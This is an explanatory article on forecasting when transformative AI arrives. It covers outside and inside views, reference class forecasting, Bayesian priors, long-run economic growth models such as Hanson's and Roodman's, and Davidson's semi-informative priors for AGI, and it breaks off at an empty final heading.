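# Outside views, inside views and priors in forecasts of when transformative AI arrives

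## What are the outside view and the inside view, and what is being forecast?

Forecasters disagree by years, sometimes decades, about when AI will match people at most intellectual work or transform the world economy. They disagree partly because they have seen different evidence, but a good deal of the disagreement comes from where they start. Some start with history, such as how fast the world economy has grown or how long people have tried to build a general AI without success. Others start with AI itself, and model how quickly computing power, algorithms and test scores are improving and what level would be enough for such AI. Psychologists call reasoning from a class of similar past cases the outside view, and reasoning from the details and causes of the case at hand the inside view. They drew the distinction while studying why people are bad at predicting how long their own projects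 will take.

### The curriculum committee

The idea goes back to *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a report for the US Department of Defense that the two psychologists published as a paper in 1979. It distinguishes two kinds of information. Singular information concerns the particular case, such as the author, style and plot of a new novel. Distributional information, or base-rate data, concerns how similar cases turned out, such as how many copies novels usually sell. People rely on singular information even when they have little of it, and neglect distributional information. Scientists and writers who have repeatedly missed deadlines still expect to meet the next one, an error that Kahneman and Tversky named the planning fallacy.

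Their explanation is partly arithmetic. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no workers strike and the weather is good. Each mishap is unlikely, so the planner ignores it, but ten independent mishaps with a 5% chance each leave a 40% chance of at least one. Their remedy was to ask how long such projects usually take instead of listing mishaps. Kahneman and Tversky called this the "external approach". The terms now used, "outside view" and "inside view", appear in a later paper, Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993).

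The standard illustration comes from Kahneman's *Beware the 'inside view'*. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After about a year the team had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and some trial lessons. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take, and the guesses ran from one and a half to two and a half years. Then he asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He rated this team below average, but not by much. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and nobody ever used the book.

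Fox's own guess had agreed with everyone else's. Kahneman (2007), in *A Short Course in Thinking About Thinking*, considered this the most revealing part of the episode, because Fox knew all the statistics but they had no effect on his forecast until somebody asked him about other teams.

Eight years falls within Fox's range, but Kahneman calls that accuracy a fluke and does not count it as evidence for the method. Fox's range came from his memory of a handful of teams, which is a poor dataset. Kahneman argues only that a well-chosen reference class (the set of past cases used for comparison) shows a forecaster roughly where the answer lies, which makes it possible to recognize an inside-view guess that is far from it.

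### Why it works for railways

Planners of roads and railways have turned the outside view into a standard procedure called reference class forecasting. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, sets out three steps. The planner picks a class of past projects that is broad enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison, works out the spread of outcomes in that class, and places the new project within that spread.

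In Flyvbjerg's data, roads cost an average of 20.4% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more and rail projects 44.7% more, and the forecasts had not improved in 70 years of records. For decades the forecasts tended to be too low, which points to a bias, because errors caused by poor data would fall on both sides of zero and shrink as the data improved. A planner can correct a stable bias without understanding what goes wrong in each project.

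Britain adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004. The Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) uses data on 355 rail and 977 road projects from around the world. The median rail project overran its base estimate by 19%, and four in five overran by 60% or less. So a railway planner who wants a four-in-five chance of staying within budget adds 60% to the base estimate.

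It seems to have helped. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that the average overrun on major British projects fell from 38% to 5% after the change. The comparison is rough, because the government no longer had records of the earlier projects and Park took the 38% from an older Treasury review. Critics also worry that managers with a generous budget will spend it. Still, British projects beat their target rate of finishing within budget, while American projects, which didn't use the method, fell short of it.

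The outside view depends on having many similar cases. The Department for Transport's consultants advise that 20 to 30 past projects are enough for a usable class if they resemble the new one. There are no past arrivals of human-level AI to put in such a class. Kahneman and Tversky described a similar problem, predicting the date of an effective cure for leukaemia, where the expert has little or no distributional information and must rely on the details of the case. Flyvbjerg acknowledges that a reference class is harder to choose for an unfamiliar technology, and that an outside view may miss outcomes without precedent.

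A change of question sometimes gets round this. Development projects in different technologies may have costs that nobody can sensibly compare, yet the percentages by which they exceed their budgets can be quite comparable. Forecasters who want an outside view of AI make a similar move when they ask how fast economies grow or how long ambitious research efforts take, since those questions at least have a record behind them. (People also use "outside view" for much looser things, including deference to experts and a sense that the whole idea sounds like science fiction, as a list in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* shows.)

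### Priors, evidence and medians

A forecaster can use both views at once, and Kahneman and Tversky proposed a rule for mixing them. Suppose an editor expects a manuscript to sell 12,000 copies, when books of its kind average 4,000. The editor reckons that, given two manuscripts, she could pick the better seller 80% of the time. Doubling that proportion and subtracting one gives 0.6, a rough measure of how closely her hunches track sales. The corrected forecast keeps that fraction of her distance from the average:

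4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies

The forecast would be 4,000 if her hunches were worthless and 12,000 if they were perfect. Much of the argument over AI dates is in effect about what number should replace that 0.6. An editor can score her past hunches, but a forecaster of AGI has no past arrivals of AGI to score against.

Bayes' rule does a related job for probabilities. A prior is the probability a person gives to a hypothesis before taking a piece of evidence into account, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if a rival hypothesis is true. With probabilities written as odds, the rule is one multiplication:

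posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose one novel in five sells well (odds of 1 to 4). Early reviewers praise 60% of the novels that will sell well and 20% of the others, so praise has a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the odds by 3 gives a praised novel odds of 3 to 4 of selling well, or a probability of about 43%.

A base rate often serves as the prior, but Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that the two are different. A base rate is information about a class of similar cases, whereas a prior is whatever information came earlier. Someone who has followed AI research for years and then reads up on economic history already has a prior, so the base rate they find in that history is new evidence.

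A forecast of a date is a spread of probability over many years. People usually quote its median, the date by which they give the event a 50% chance of having happened. A chance that the event never happens makes the median later, as with Fox's curriculum teams. If the successful teams finished at an even rate between years seven and ten, the median successful team took eight and a half years. But 40% of teams never finished, so it took nine and a half years for half of *all* the teams to finish. If more than half had given up, there would have been no median date. In the same way, someone who doubts that AGI is possible will give a later median than a colleague who doesn't, even if the two agree on how long the work would take.

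The median also doesn't show how lopsided a forecast is. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecaster Eli Lifland gave a median of mid-2032 for the complete automation of coding at an AI company. He gave a 10% chance that it would happen by mid-2027, five years before the median, and a 90% chance that it would happen by 2085, more than 50 years after it.

### What forecasters put dates on

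"When will AI arrive?" is several questions, and forecasters have answered at least seven of them.

| Milestone | What is true once it arrives |
|---|---|
| AGI (artificial general intelligence) | AI can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost |
| Transformative AI | AI has had an effect on the world comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution |
| Explosive growth | World output is growing by more than 30% a year |
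| Full automation of work | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people |
| Automated Coder (AC) | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI can match or beat the best human specialists in nearly every kind of intellectual work |

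The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, uses the terms AC, SAR and TED-AI for stages in the automation of AI research. Like AGI, these terms describe what AI can do. Transformative AI and explosive growth describe what happens to the world, which can lag well behind AI's abilities because factories take time to build and laws and habits take time to change. These changes could also come before AGI, since AI that still fails at some human tasks might be enough to transform an economy. Growth of 30% a year doubles world output in under three years.

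The labels can be misleading. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses "AGI" in its charts to mean TED-AI, which must match the top experts in every field, a harder test than matching an ordinary person.

Small changes in a question's wording can shift forecasts by decades. The AI Futures Project notes that a 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median of 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. The earlier date comes from a question about when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the later one from a question about every occupation. Because an occupation is a set of tasks, the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had not thought very hard about the question, and it makes either date alone a weak guide to what AI researchers expect.

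Professional forecasters also give different dates for different milestones, and for better reasons. When Lifland's median for AC was mid-2032, his median for TED-AI was about the start of 2035. An AI that writes all of a company's code may still be poor at choosing which experiments to run, and an AI that is good at research may still be far from able to do all cognitive work. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November 2026 its contributors all thought SAR would likely arrive during 2027. They gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, so anyone at the low end puts the median for it in 2028 or later.

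Which of two forecasters expects AI sooner can depend on the milestone. A commenter on the forum copy of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gave a forecast a little earlier than Lifland's for AC and later than his for TED-AI.

The milestone alone does not always define what is being forecast, because forecasts also come with conditions. Later in 2026, the AI Futures Project announced that in giving dates it would from then on assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. Until then, its supplementary notes had implied some allowance for such slowdowns, while some of the forecasters had assumed none.

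## What does the long record of economic growth suggest about the date?

World output is one of the few quantities in this debate with a long record. Economic historians have rough estimates going back to 10,000 BCE and earlier, so a forecaster can check how often growth has sped up, and by how much. Forecasters can use this record to estimate a date for explosive growth (above 30% a year), and only indirectly a date for AI. AI is the most likely cause of growth that fast and would have to come first, so the date for explosive growth is also a rough latest date for AI.

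Forecasters have drawn three different curves through the record. In one, growth continues at a few percent a year to 2100 and beyond. In another, growth jumps some time this century to a rate at which the economy doubles in weeks. In the third, growth keeps accelerating until output becomes infinite around 2047.

### A few percent a year

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, with little variation. The simplest forecast is that rich countries will keep growing at about this rate, poor ones will slow down as they catch up, and world population will level off. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, puts the resulting growth of world output at 2.5% a year or less. World output in 2100 would then be about seven times that of 2019, but annual growth would never come near 30%.

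Roodman calls this the inside view because it rests on particulars such as birth rates and catch-up growth. It could equally be called an outside view that takes the last 150 or 200 years as its reference class. The dispute would then be over how far back the reference class should go.

Most economists seem to rely on the short record, covering roughly the last century. Davidson's (2021) report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, cites a survey in which experts expected world income per person to grow by 2.1% a year to 2100. All of them gave at least a 90% chance that the average would stay below 5%. But the survey had shown them growth figures only for 1900–2000, and it didn't mention AI. The experts rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10. Their answers summarize what the last century suggests fairly well, but they are weak evidence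 for ignoring the longer record.

Steady growth is also hard to explain. Robert Solow's standard model from the 1950s produces it by assuming that technology improves at a steady rate. Models of where technology comes from usually produce steady growth only if one parameter has exactly the right value. Growth keeps accelerating if the parameter is slightly higher and fades toward zero if it is slightly lower. Davidson's preferred explanation, in which he has about 75% confidence, is that ideas keep getting harder to find while the number of people looking for them has grown exponentially. The United Nations expects population growth to slow, and if this explanation is right, income growth will then slow too, unless machines are also used to find ideas.

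### Growth in jumps

The economist Robin Hanson reads the record as a few separate economies, or "modes", each of which grew at its own constant rate until a faster one overtook it. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits this pattern to two million years of world output, using estimates mostly from the economic historian Brad DeLong. Hanson's preferred fit has three modes.

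| Growth mode | Time for output to double | Became the largest part of the economy | Doublings of output it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and foraging | 224,000 years | about 2 million BCE | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | more than 9.2 |

The doubling time in the last row is shorter than that of the 1990s, when the world economy doubled about every 15 years. This is because in Hanson's fit, the industrial revolution is a slow transition between growth modes that would only reach its midpoint in 2020, with growth still rising toward about 12% a year. A simpler fit, which just adds exponentials together, gives industry a doubling time of 15 years, but it needs an extra mode in the 1700s, doubling every 58 years, that doesn't correspond to any obvious way of life.

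Hanson then assumed that the next jump would resemble the earlier ones. Each mode had grown roughly 150 to 250 times faster than the one before it (he counted the slow evolution of animal brains as the mode before hunting). Dividing 6.3 years by those ratios gives the next economy a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

Hanson estimated the date by counting doublings. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, it would have ended in 1976 or 1996, but it didn't. If it lasts for 16, as the growth of animal brains did, it will end in 2072. A different way of counting gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. Hanson concluded that anyone who takes the pattern seriously should expect a jump within the next century or so.

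That is a forecast from a sample of two or three, and Hanson's own check shows how uncertain the timing is. Using only data up to 1900, his preferred fit put the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2060 instead of 2020, and predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the twentieth century, when it actually grew 37-fold. The simpler fit did much better, predicting 35-fold growth. Growth since 2000 has also been slower than the preferred fit predicted. World output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, when the doubling time should have been falling from 15 years towards 6.3. Hanson continued to rely on the pattern in his later dispute with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky over how to forecast AI.

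The date of 2150 that people sometimes credit to Hanson comes from a separate calculation in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998). He modelled how much of the world's capital goes into making more capital. In the model, growth becomes extremely fast as that share nears a ceiling. He estimated that the share was at 13% of the ceiling in 1750 and 68% in 1995, and a straight line through his figures reaches 100% around 2150. The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that the line rested on three usable data points. Hanson agreed that it was shaky and pointed to his new work on growth modes.

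In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a mailing-list message of June 1998, Hanson wrote, based on the new work, that the next jump might come within about 50 years. His essay with the 2150 date appeared the same month. He had extrapolated a different series from economic history in each, and the resulting dates were about a century apart.

### Growth that feeds on itself

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 2,000 years of population figures and found that it reached infinity in 2026. They gave the date as Friday 13 November, apparently as a joke. The population did not stay on the curve. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, notes that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

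Their curve was hyperbolic, meaning the percentage growth rate rises as the total rises. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer explained why population might grow this way. More people have more ideas, better ideas help them produce more food, and more food supports more people. Ideas matter because sharing them doesn't use them up. Two farms can use the same plough design, even though each needs its own plough.

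In a worked example from Roodman, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it doubles all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. Reinvesting at the same rate, the economy adds four units to each input in the next generation, which triples them and raises output ninefold, to 36. Growth per generation rises from fourfold to ninefold even though the economy saves the same share of its income.

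Kremer also compared five regions that had lost contact with one another. Their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE exactly matched their ranking by level of technology in 1500. Davidson counts this in favour of the theory, though he points out that Eurasia may also have started with better plants and animals to domesticate. With only five regions, we can't tell the two explanations apart.

The usual equation for hyperbolic growth is

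dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

where Y is output, a is a constant and b measures the strength of the feedback. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, g = aY^b. If b is zero, growth is an ordinary constant percentage. If b is 1, doubling output doubles the growth rate.

To find when output becomes infinite, put the Y terms on one side and integrate from today's output, Y₀:

Y₀^(−b) − Y^(−b) = abt

As Y grows without limit, Y^(−b) shrinks to zero, which leaves t = 1/(abY₀^b). Since aY₀^b is just today's growth rate, the waiting time is

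T = 1/(b × current growth rate)

At 3% growth, the wait is 1/(0.5 × 0.03), or about 67 years, if b = 0.5, and about 33 years if b = 1. The same formula applies at every later moment, so a tenth of the wait remains when growth has risen tenfold to 30%. Explosive growth therefore begins after 60 years in the first case and 30 in the second.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a less formal version of the argument in 2017 by counting doublings. Starting from the year 1, DeLong's estimates have output doubling in 1,000 years, then in about 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The most recent doubling times were longer, at 20 years and then more than 20. Christiano nevertheless expected the shortening to resume, and guessed that the economy would be doubling every few years within something like 20 to 80 years.

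### Roodman's date of 2047

Roodman added randomness to the hyperbolic curve, using mathematics from the pricing of stock options, to give it proper margins of error. Growth at each moment in his model has a part that depends on output, as in the equation above, a constant part for wear and tear, and a random shock. A shock such as a plague or a lucky invention affects all later output, so the model generates a range of possible histories. Roodman looked for the parameters that make each recorded figure most probable given the one before. His output figures run from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, which is four million people living on $400 a year, to $73.6 trillion in 2019.

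His preferred fit gives b = 0.55 and a median date for infinite output of 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. That range covers only the uncertainty in the median, and the possible dates spread a little more widely. Davidson used the same model to estimate the first year of 30% growth and got a median of 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. Neither range allows for the chance that the equation is wrong, so both are too narrow to adopt as they stand.

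The waiting-time formula shows why the fitted curve gives a date as early as 2047. With b = 0.55 and growth of 3%, the wait from 2019 would be 61 years, until about 2080. For the wait to end in 2047, growth would already have to be about 6.5%. The fitted curve in effect assumes that an economy of today's size normally grows at 6.5% and that recent growth has been lower by chance.

The median date also depends on the data used. Other versions of the fit, which start a million years ago or use yearly figures after 1950, put it between 2041 and 2060. Fitting the model to population instead of output moves it to 2175. The model fails when fitted to income per person, and the typical simulated history explodes before 6600 BCE.

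Nobody, including Roodman, takes the infinity literally. In the equation, every invention spreads around the world instantly, but real inventions take time to adopt. If the model is run in finite steps, its values become enormous but never infinite. Energy is also limited. When Roodman added natural resources that growth uses up, his simulated economy took off and then collapsed to nothing. He interprets the infinity as a sign that the current pace of growth is unstable, and thinks the economy could spike or plunge. A forecaster can also ask when growth reaches a finite rate such as 30%, which happens only a few years before the model reaches infinity.

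### The acceleration that stopped

The hyperbolic curve fits the last sixty years poorly. By Davidson's figures, growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. On a hyperbolic curve, each tenfold rise takes a tenth as long as the one before. The first took 6,400 years and the second about 500, so the third should have taken about 50 years and brought growth to 30% by the 1950s. Growth was about 6% a year in the mid-1960s and has since fallen to little more than half that. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also finds that the last half-century lagged far behind the long-run trend.

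Roodman's model treats some of this as bad luck, but its predicted date keeps moving later. The median date for infinite output was 2031, or 31 years away, when he used data up to 2000, and 2047, or 28 years away, when he used data up to 2019.

The best reply is that the feedback loop broke around 1880, when people in rich countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer. More output no longer led to more people, so it no longer led to proportionally more ideas. Davidson finds that growth models without the link from output to population stop accelerating, as the economy did. His *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, written while he was working on his report, argues that steady growth since 1880 is compatible with faster growth later, if something restores the link. AI could do so, because more output could buy more machines that do workers' jobs.

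Davidson considered a rival explanation, that new ideas became much harder to find in the twentieth century. He thinks it less likely, because in several models growth would have kept accelerating anyway if population had continued to respond to output.

This explanation is a defense of the mechanism but not of Roodman's 2047 date, which comes from a curve in which the loop runs without interruption from 10,000 BCE to the present. If the loop broke during the slow century, forecasting a date requires an estimate of when AI will restore it. The growth record has no information about that and can only suggest what might happen afterwards.

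The quality of the ancient data is another problem. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population figures Roodman uses, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Estimates of world output before about 1800 are mostly a guess at population multiplied by a subsistence income. The published population series rarely differ by more than 30%, but their authors borrowed from one another, so the agreement is only weak evidence that they are accurate.

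Roodman tested for this by cutting his earliest figures to about a third and adjusting later ones by less and less. This moved the median from 2047 to 2050, and raising the figures in the same way moved it to 2043. So a consistent bias in the ancient figures would barely change the date. The test can't rule out errors that go up in one millennium and down in the next, which could make a series of steps look like a smooth curve. In a discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, Roodman conceded that with data this bad, elaborate statistics may be no more useful than verbal argument.

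The forecast depends partly on whether growth accelerated smoothly or in steps. Ben Garfinkel has suggested that it rose in one slow step around the industrial revolution, without accelerating steadily beforehand. Roodman's results give him some support. When fitted only to data up to 1700, the model assigned about a 5% chance to output as high as that of 1820, and output in 1870 and 1913 was again above its 90th percentile. If there was one big step, there is no smooth trend to extend to 2047. Davidson replies that anyone who believes growth rose in steps must still explain why there will be no more of them. *A note on historical economic growth* uses the same reasoning to return to Hanson's question of whether a still faster growth mode is possible, and Hanson's timing was already less precise than Roodman's.

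### Would AI bring explosive growth?

Davidson's report puts the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%. He gets this figure by multiplying a chance of over 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of over one in three that it then produces growth of 30% a year.

The case for the second number comes from ordinary growth economics. Adding laptops helps until every worker has one, and then the extras sit idle. If AI could replace the worker as well as the laptop, more investment would keep producing more output, some of which would pay for more AI. Davidson added this assumption to a range of standard models, and most of them produced explosive growth, including models in which ideas get harder to find. The automation has to be very broad, though, because a few essential tasks that only people can do might hold back the rest of the economy. He also saw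 no sign of a take-off in the economic statistics and thought explosive growth unlikely within 20 years, a period that includes nearly half of the dates from Roodman's model.

Economists who reviewed the report were more doubtful. Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, called 30% growth very unlikely. Davidson had argued that another tenfold rise in growth has a precedent, because growth already rose tenfold from 0.3% to 3%. Jones answered that the ratio depends entirely on the starting figure. If ancient growth was 0.03%, the precedent is a hundredfold rise, and if it was zero, the precedent is infinite. He argued that history instead shows that growth can rise by about three percentage points. He added that 30% growth would make people roughly a thousand times richer in 25 years, whereas the average American income today is only about a hundred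 times the starvation level.

Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same argument to dismiss 3% growth, and would have been wrong. He proposed counting only growth rates that lasted for several doublings of output, which keeps the ratio from growing without limit. That seems reasonable, but it leaves only one or two precedents, as Davidson more or less accepts. He uses the tenfold rise only to answer people who dismiss 30% growth out of hand.

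Jones's stronger objection is that bottlenecks limit growth. In 2018 an Illinois farmer with one combine harvester harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours. Such machines made food cheap, and agriculture shrank from about half of American output to a couple of percent, leaving an economy made up of whatever people were still slow at. Computing has improved by more than 30% a year for decades without speeding up overall growth. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them wouldn't get anyone across town faster. Jones also thought machine learning was nowhere near taking over general cognitive work. That looks much less plausible now, but the point about bottlenecks doesn't depend on it.

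Davidson replied that the world could grow quickly by making wider use of the technology it already has. Some people spend a million dollars a year, about a hundred times the average world income. If AI raised everyone to that level in 18 years, growth would average about 30% a year, even without new products such as faster aeroplanes. Expert advice, teaching and medical diagnosis could also become abundant with little new construction.

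Another reviewer was unconvinced, arguing that very rich people don't buy 60,000 times as many refrigerators as everyone else. They invest most of their money and spend much of the rest on things that take a lot of human labour. People whose productivity rose by 30% a year might also choose to work much less. This reviewer put the chance of explosive growth in *productivity* at about 20% if AI could do every human task, but the chance of explosive growth in *output* at roughly zero.

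Since 2021 the first of Davidson's two numbers has come to look far too low. The AI Futures Project's forecasters now give roughly even odds that AI will match the top experts in nearly every field before 2028. Someone who thinks such AI is nearly certain this century, and keeps Davidson's second number, should put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at more than one in three. Someone who agrees with the second reviewer can accept the same dates for AI and still expect world output to grow by a few percent a year.

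## What does the record of attempts to build AGI suggest about the date?

We can't tell from the growth record when AI will arrive, but we can also look at the record of AI research. Researchers have been trying to build a machine with general intelligence since 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, and nobody has succeeded yet. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, estimates how likely AGI is by a given year from that record alone. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has received one short message a year since then. The message gives the number of AI researchers, the amount of computation they use, and whether anyone has built AGI, but nothing else about what AI systems can do. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI arriving by a particular year.

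Davidson's central estimate is about an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. He chose that year because Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2016 that transformative AI had a better than 10% chance of arriving within 20 years.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the sun has some fixed chance of rising each day, and that before the first day every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After s successes in n trials, the chance of success on the next trial is then

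(s + 1)/(n + 2)

This is the same as adding two imaginary trials to the record, one success and one failure.

To apply the rule to AGI, we count each calendar year as a trial and the arrival of AGI as a success. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66. If 2021 was also a failure, the chance for 2022 was 1/67, and so on. The chance of 16 more failures is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. Nearly everything cancels, leaving 65/81, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is about 20%.

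The same rule puts the chance of AGI at 1/2 in the first year and 91% within the first ten years. These answers are absurd, because ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly. The answers also depend on how long a trial lasts. The ten-year figure rises to 99% if each month is a trial, and falls to 83% if each trial takes two years.

The excess optimism of 1956 carries over to the present, because under Laplace's rule the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is that it hasn't arrived so far. Davidson, in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, compares this to seeing a building that has been up for a month and guessing that it will stand for about another month. We know that buildings usually last for years and that hard research usually takes decades. Laplace's rule ignores such knowledge, so it would give the same forecast for building a ladder to the moon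 as for touching a goat.

### A lower starting chance

Davidson keeps the imaginary trials but changes how many there are. Let f be the chance of success on the first trial, and let v be the number of imaginary successes, which he calls virtual successes. If v successes make up a fraction f of the imaginary trials, there must be v/f imaginary trials in all. Each real failure adds one to the number of trials and nothing to the number of successes. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is therefore

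v/(v/f + n)

Laplace's rule is the special case where f = 1/2 and v = 1.

The value of v controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Suppose f is 1/100 and 50 years have passed without AGI. If v is 1, the yearly chance drops to 1/150. If v is 0.1, it drops to 1/600. That seems too large a drop, since 50 failures in a row are not very surprising when each year has a 1% chance. If v is 10, it drops only to 1/105, which would make sense only for someone who already knew precisely how hard AGI was. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1, and mostly uses 1.

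His central value for f is 1/300. After 65 failed years, from 1957 to 2021, the chance for the next year is 1/(300 + 65), or 1/365. The chance over the 15 years to the end of 2036 is

1 − (364/365 × 365/366 × … × 378/379) = 1 − 364/379 ≈ 4%

The long run of failures lowers the yearly chance of AGI only from 1/300 to 1/365, a drop of less than a fifth. The failures alone can't justify a very low forecast, though people sometimes cite them to argue that AGI must be far off. If f is 1/1000, the chance by 2036 is 1.5%, and ignoring the failures would raise it only to 1.6%, so nearly all of the pessimism comes from the starting estimate for 1956. The failures lower optimistic forecasts more. With v = 1 and yearly trials since 1956, even someone who started with Laplace's 1/2 can't now give AGI more than a 20% chance by 2036.

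The estimate also depends on the year the count starts. If f is 1/100, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 8.9% counting from 1956, and 12% counting from 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as a human brain may have. Counting from 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since then, lowers the chance to 0.2%, but this treats a year of Stone Age farming as an attempt at AGI equal to a year of modern computer science. When Davidson weights the years by how much technology improved in them, the seven thousand years before 1956 count as only 139 trials, and the chance rises to 5%.

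### Where the figure of 1/300 comes from

The forecast depends more on f than on any other choice. With yearly trials since 1956, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 12% if f is 1/50 and only 0.5% if f is 1/3000. Davidson uses four reference classes to look for a sensible value.

| Reference class | Suggested value of f | How much he relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; perhaps 1/300, or 1/50 on an optimistic reading | Most |
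| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Other major technologies that scientists are now trying to build | Below 1/100, or more strictly 1/300 | Little |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

Scientific fields have achieved some ambitious goals within decades. In 1930 physicists did not know about the strong nuclear force, and by 1951 there was a nuclear power plant. Davidson lists 11 such achievements, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list contains only successes, he uses a probability well below what it suggests. A 1/300 chance of AGI in the first year of trying implies a 25% chance within the first 100 years.

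He counts two cases of technology transforming society, the arrival of farming and the industrial revolution. Two cases in 10,000 years would suggest a yearly chance of 1/5000. He gets a much higher figure by assuming that such a change is more likely in years when technology improves faster, as it has in modern times. AGI is only one of the technologies that could cause such a change, so this figure is an upper limit on the yearly chance of AGI.

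The other two classes have less influence on the estimate. Scientists are pursuing perhaps ten technologies as important as AGI, and a high value of f for all of them would imply more breakthroughs per decade than anyone expects. The class of mathematical conjectures has the best data, which AI Impacts collected, but proving a theorem may not be much like building AGI.

Davidson chooses a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. He also conceded in an online discussion that knowing about the failures may have influenced his choice, which would count the same evidence twice and make the forecast probability too low.

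### Counting effort instead of years

A year of AI research in 2020 involved far more people and computers than a year in 1960. Davidson therefore tries two other definitions of a trial.

One is a 1% increase in the total number of years researchers have spent on AI. Using percentages builds in diminishing returns, since going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 counts the same as going from 100 to 200. He sets the scale so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the long-run average for American research, gets the same forecast as before. But the number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year. At that rate, the total goes through about two and a half times as many 1% increases each year as it would at 4.3%.

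In units of a typical field's year, the 64 calendar years to 2020 then contain about 159 failures, and the 16 years to 2036 contain about 40 further attempts. With v = 1, the chance of success in the next k trials is k/(1/f − 1 + n + k), which gives

40/(299 + 159 + 40) ≈ 8%

The faster growth adds failures to the past as well as attempts to the future. The forecast still doubles, because the 299 imaginary failures outnumber the real ones and their number stays fixed.

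The other definition is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to train an AI system. In 2020 that record belonged to OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which cost about $4.6 million to train. Davidson assumed that by 2036 computation would be a hundred times cheaper and the largest training run would cost between $100 million and $100 billion.

He also had to decide how much computation to count as equivalent to a given amount of research. An OpenAI study had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for one image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total research effort had roughly doubled over that time, so he treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computation. This gives a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 with the low spending figure and 13% with the high one. Other versions, based on estimates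 of the computation in a human childhood or in all of evolution, give higher figures and bring his central estimate to 15%.

The results for 2036, as Davidson summarizes them, are:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Growth in research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Growth in computation | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| Weighted combination | 1% | 8% | 18% |

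The combined estimate of the probability of AGI by 2100 is 20%, with a range from 5% to 35%, so the median date falls after 2100. Epoch AI's illustrated guide, *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), puts the central curve at about 11% in 2050, which implies roughly 13% in 2060.

### Several rules at once

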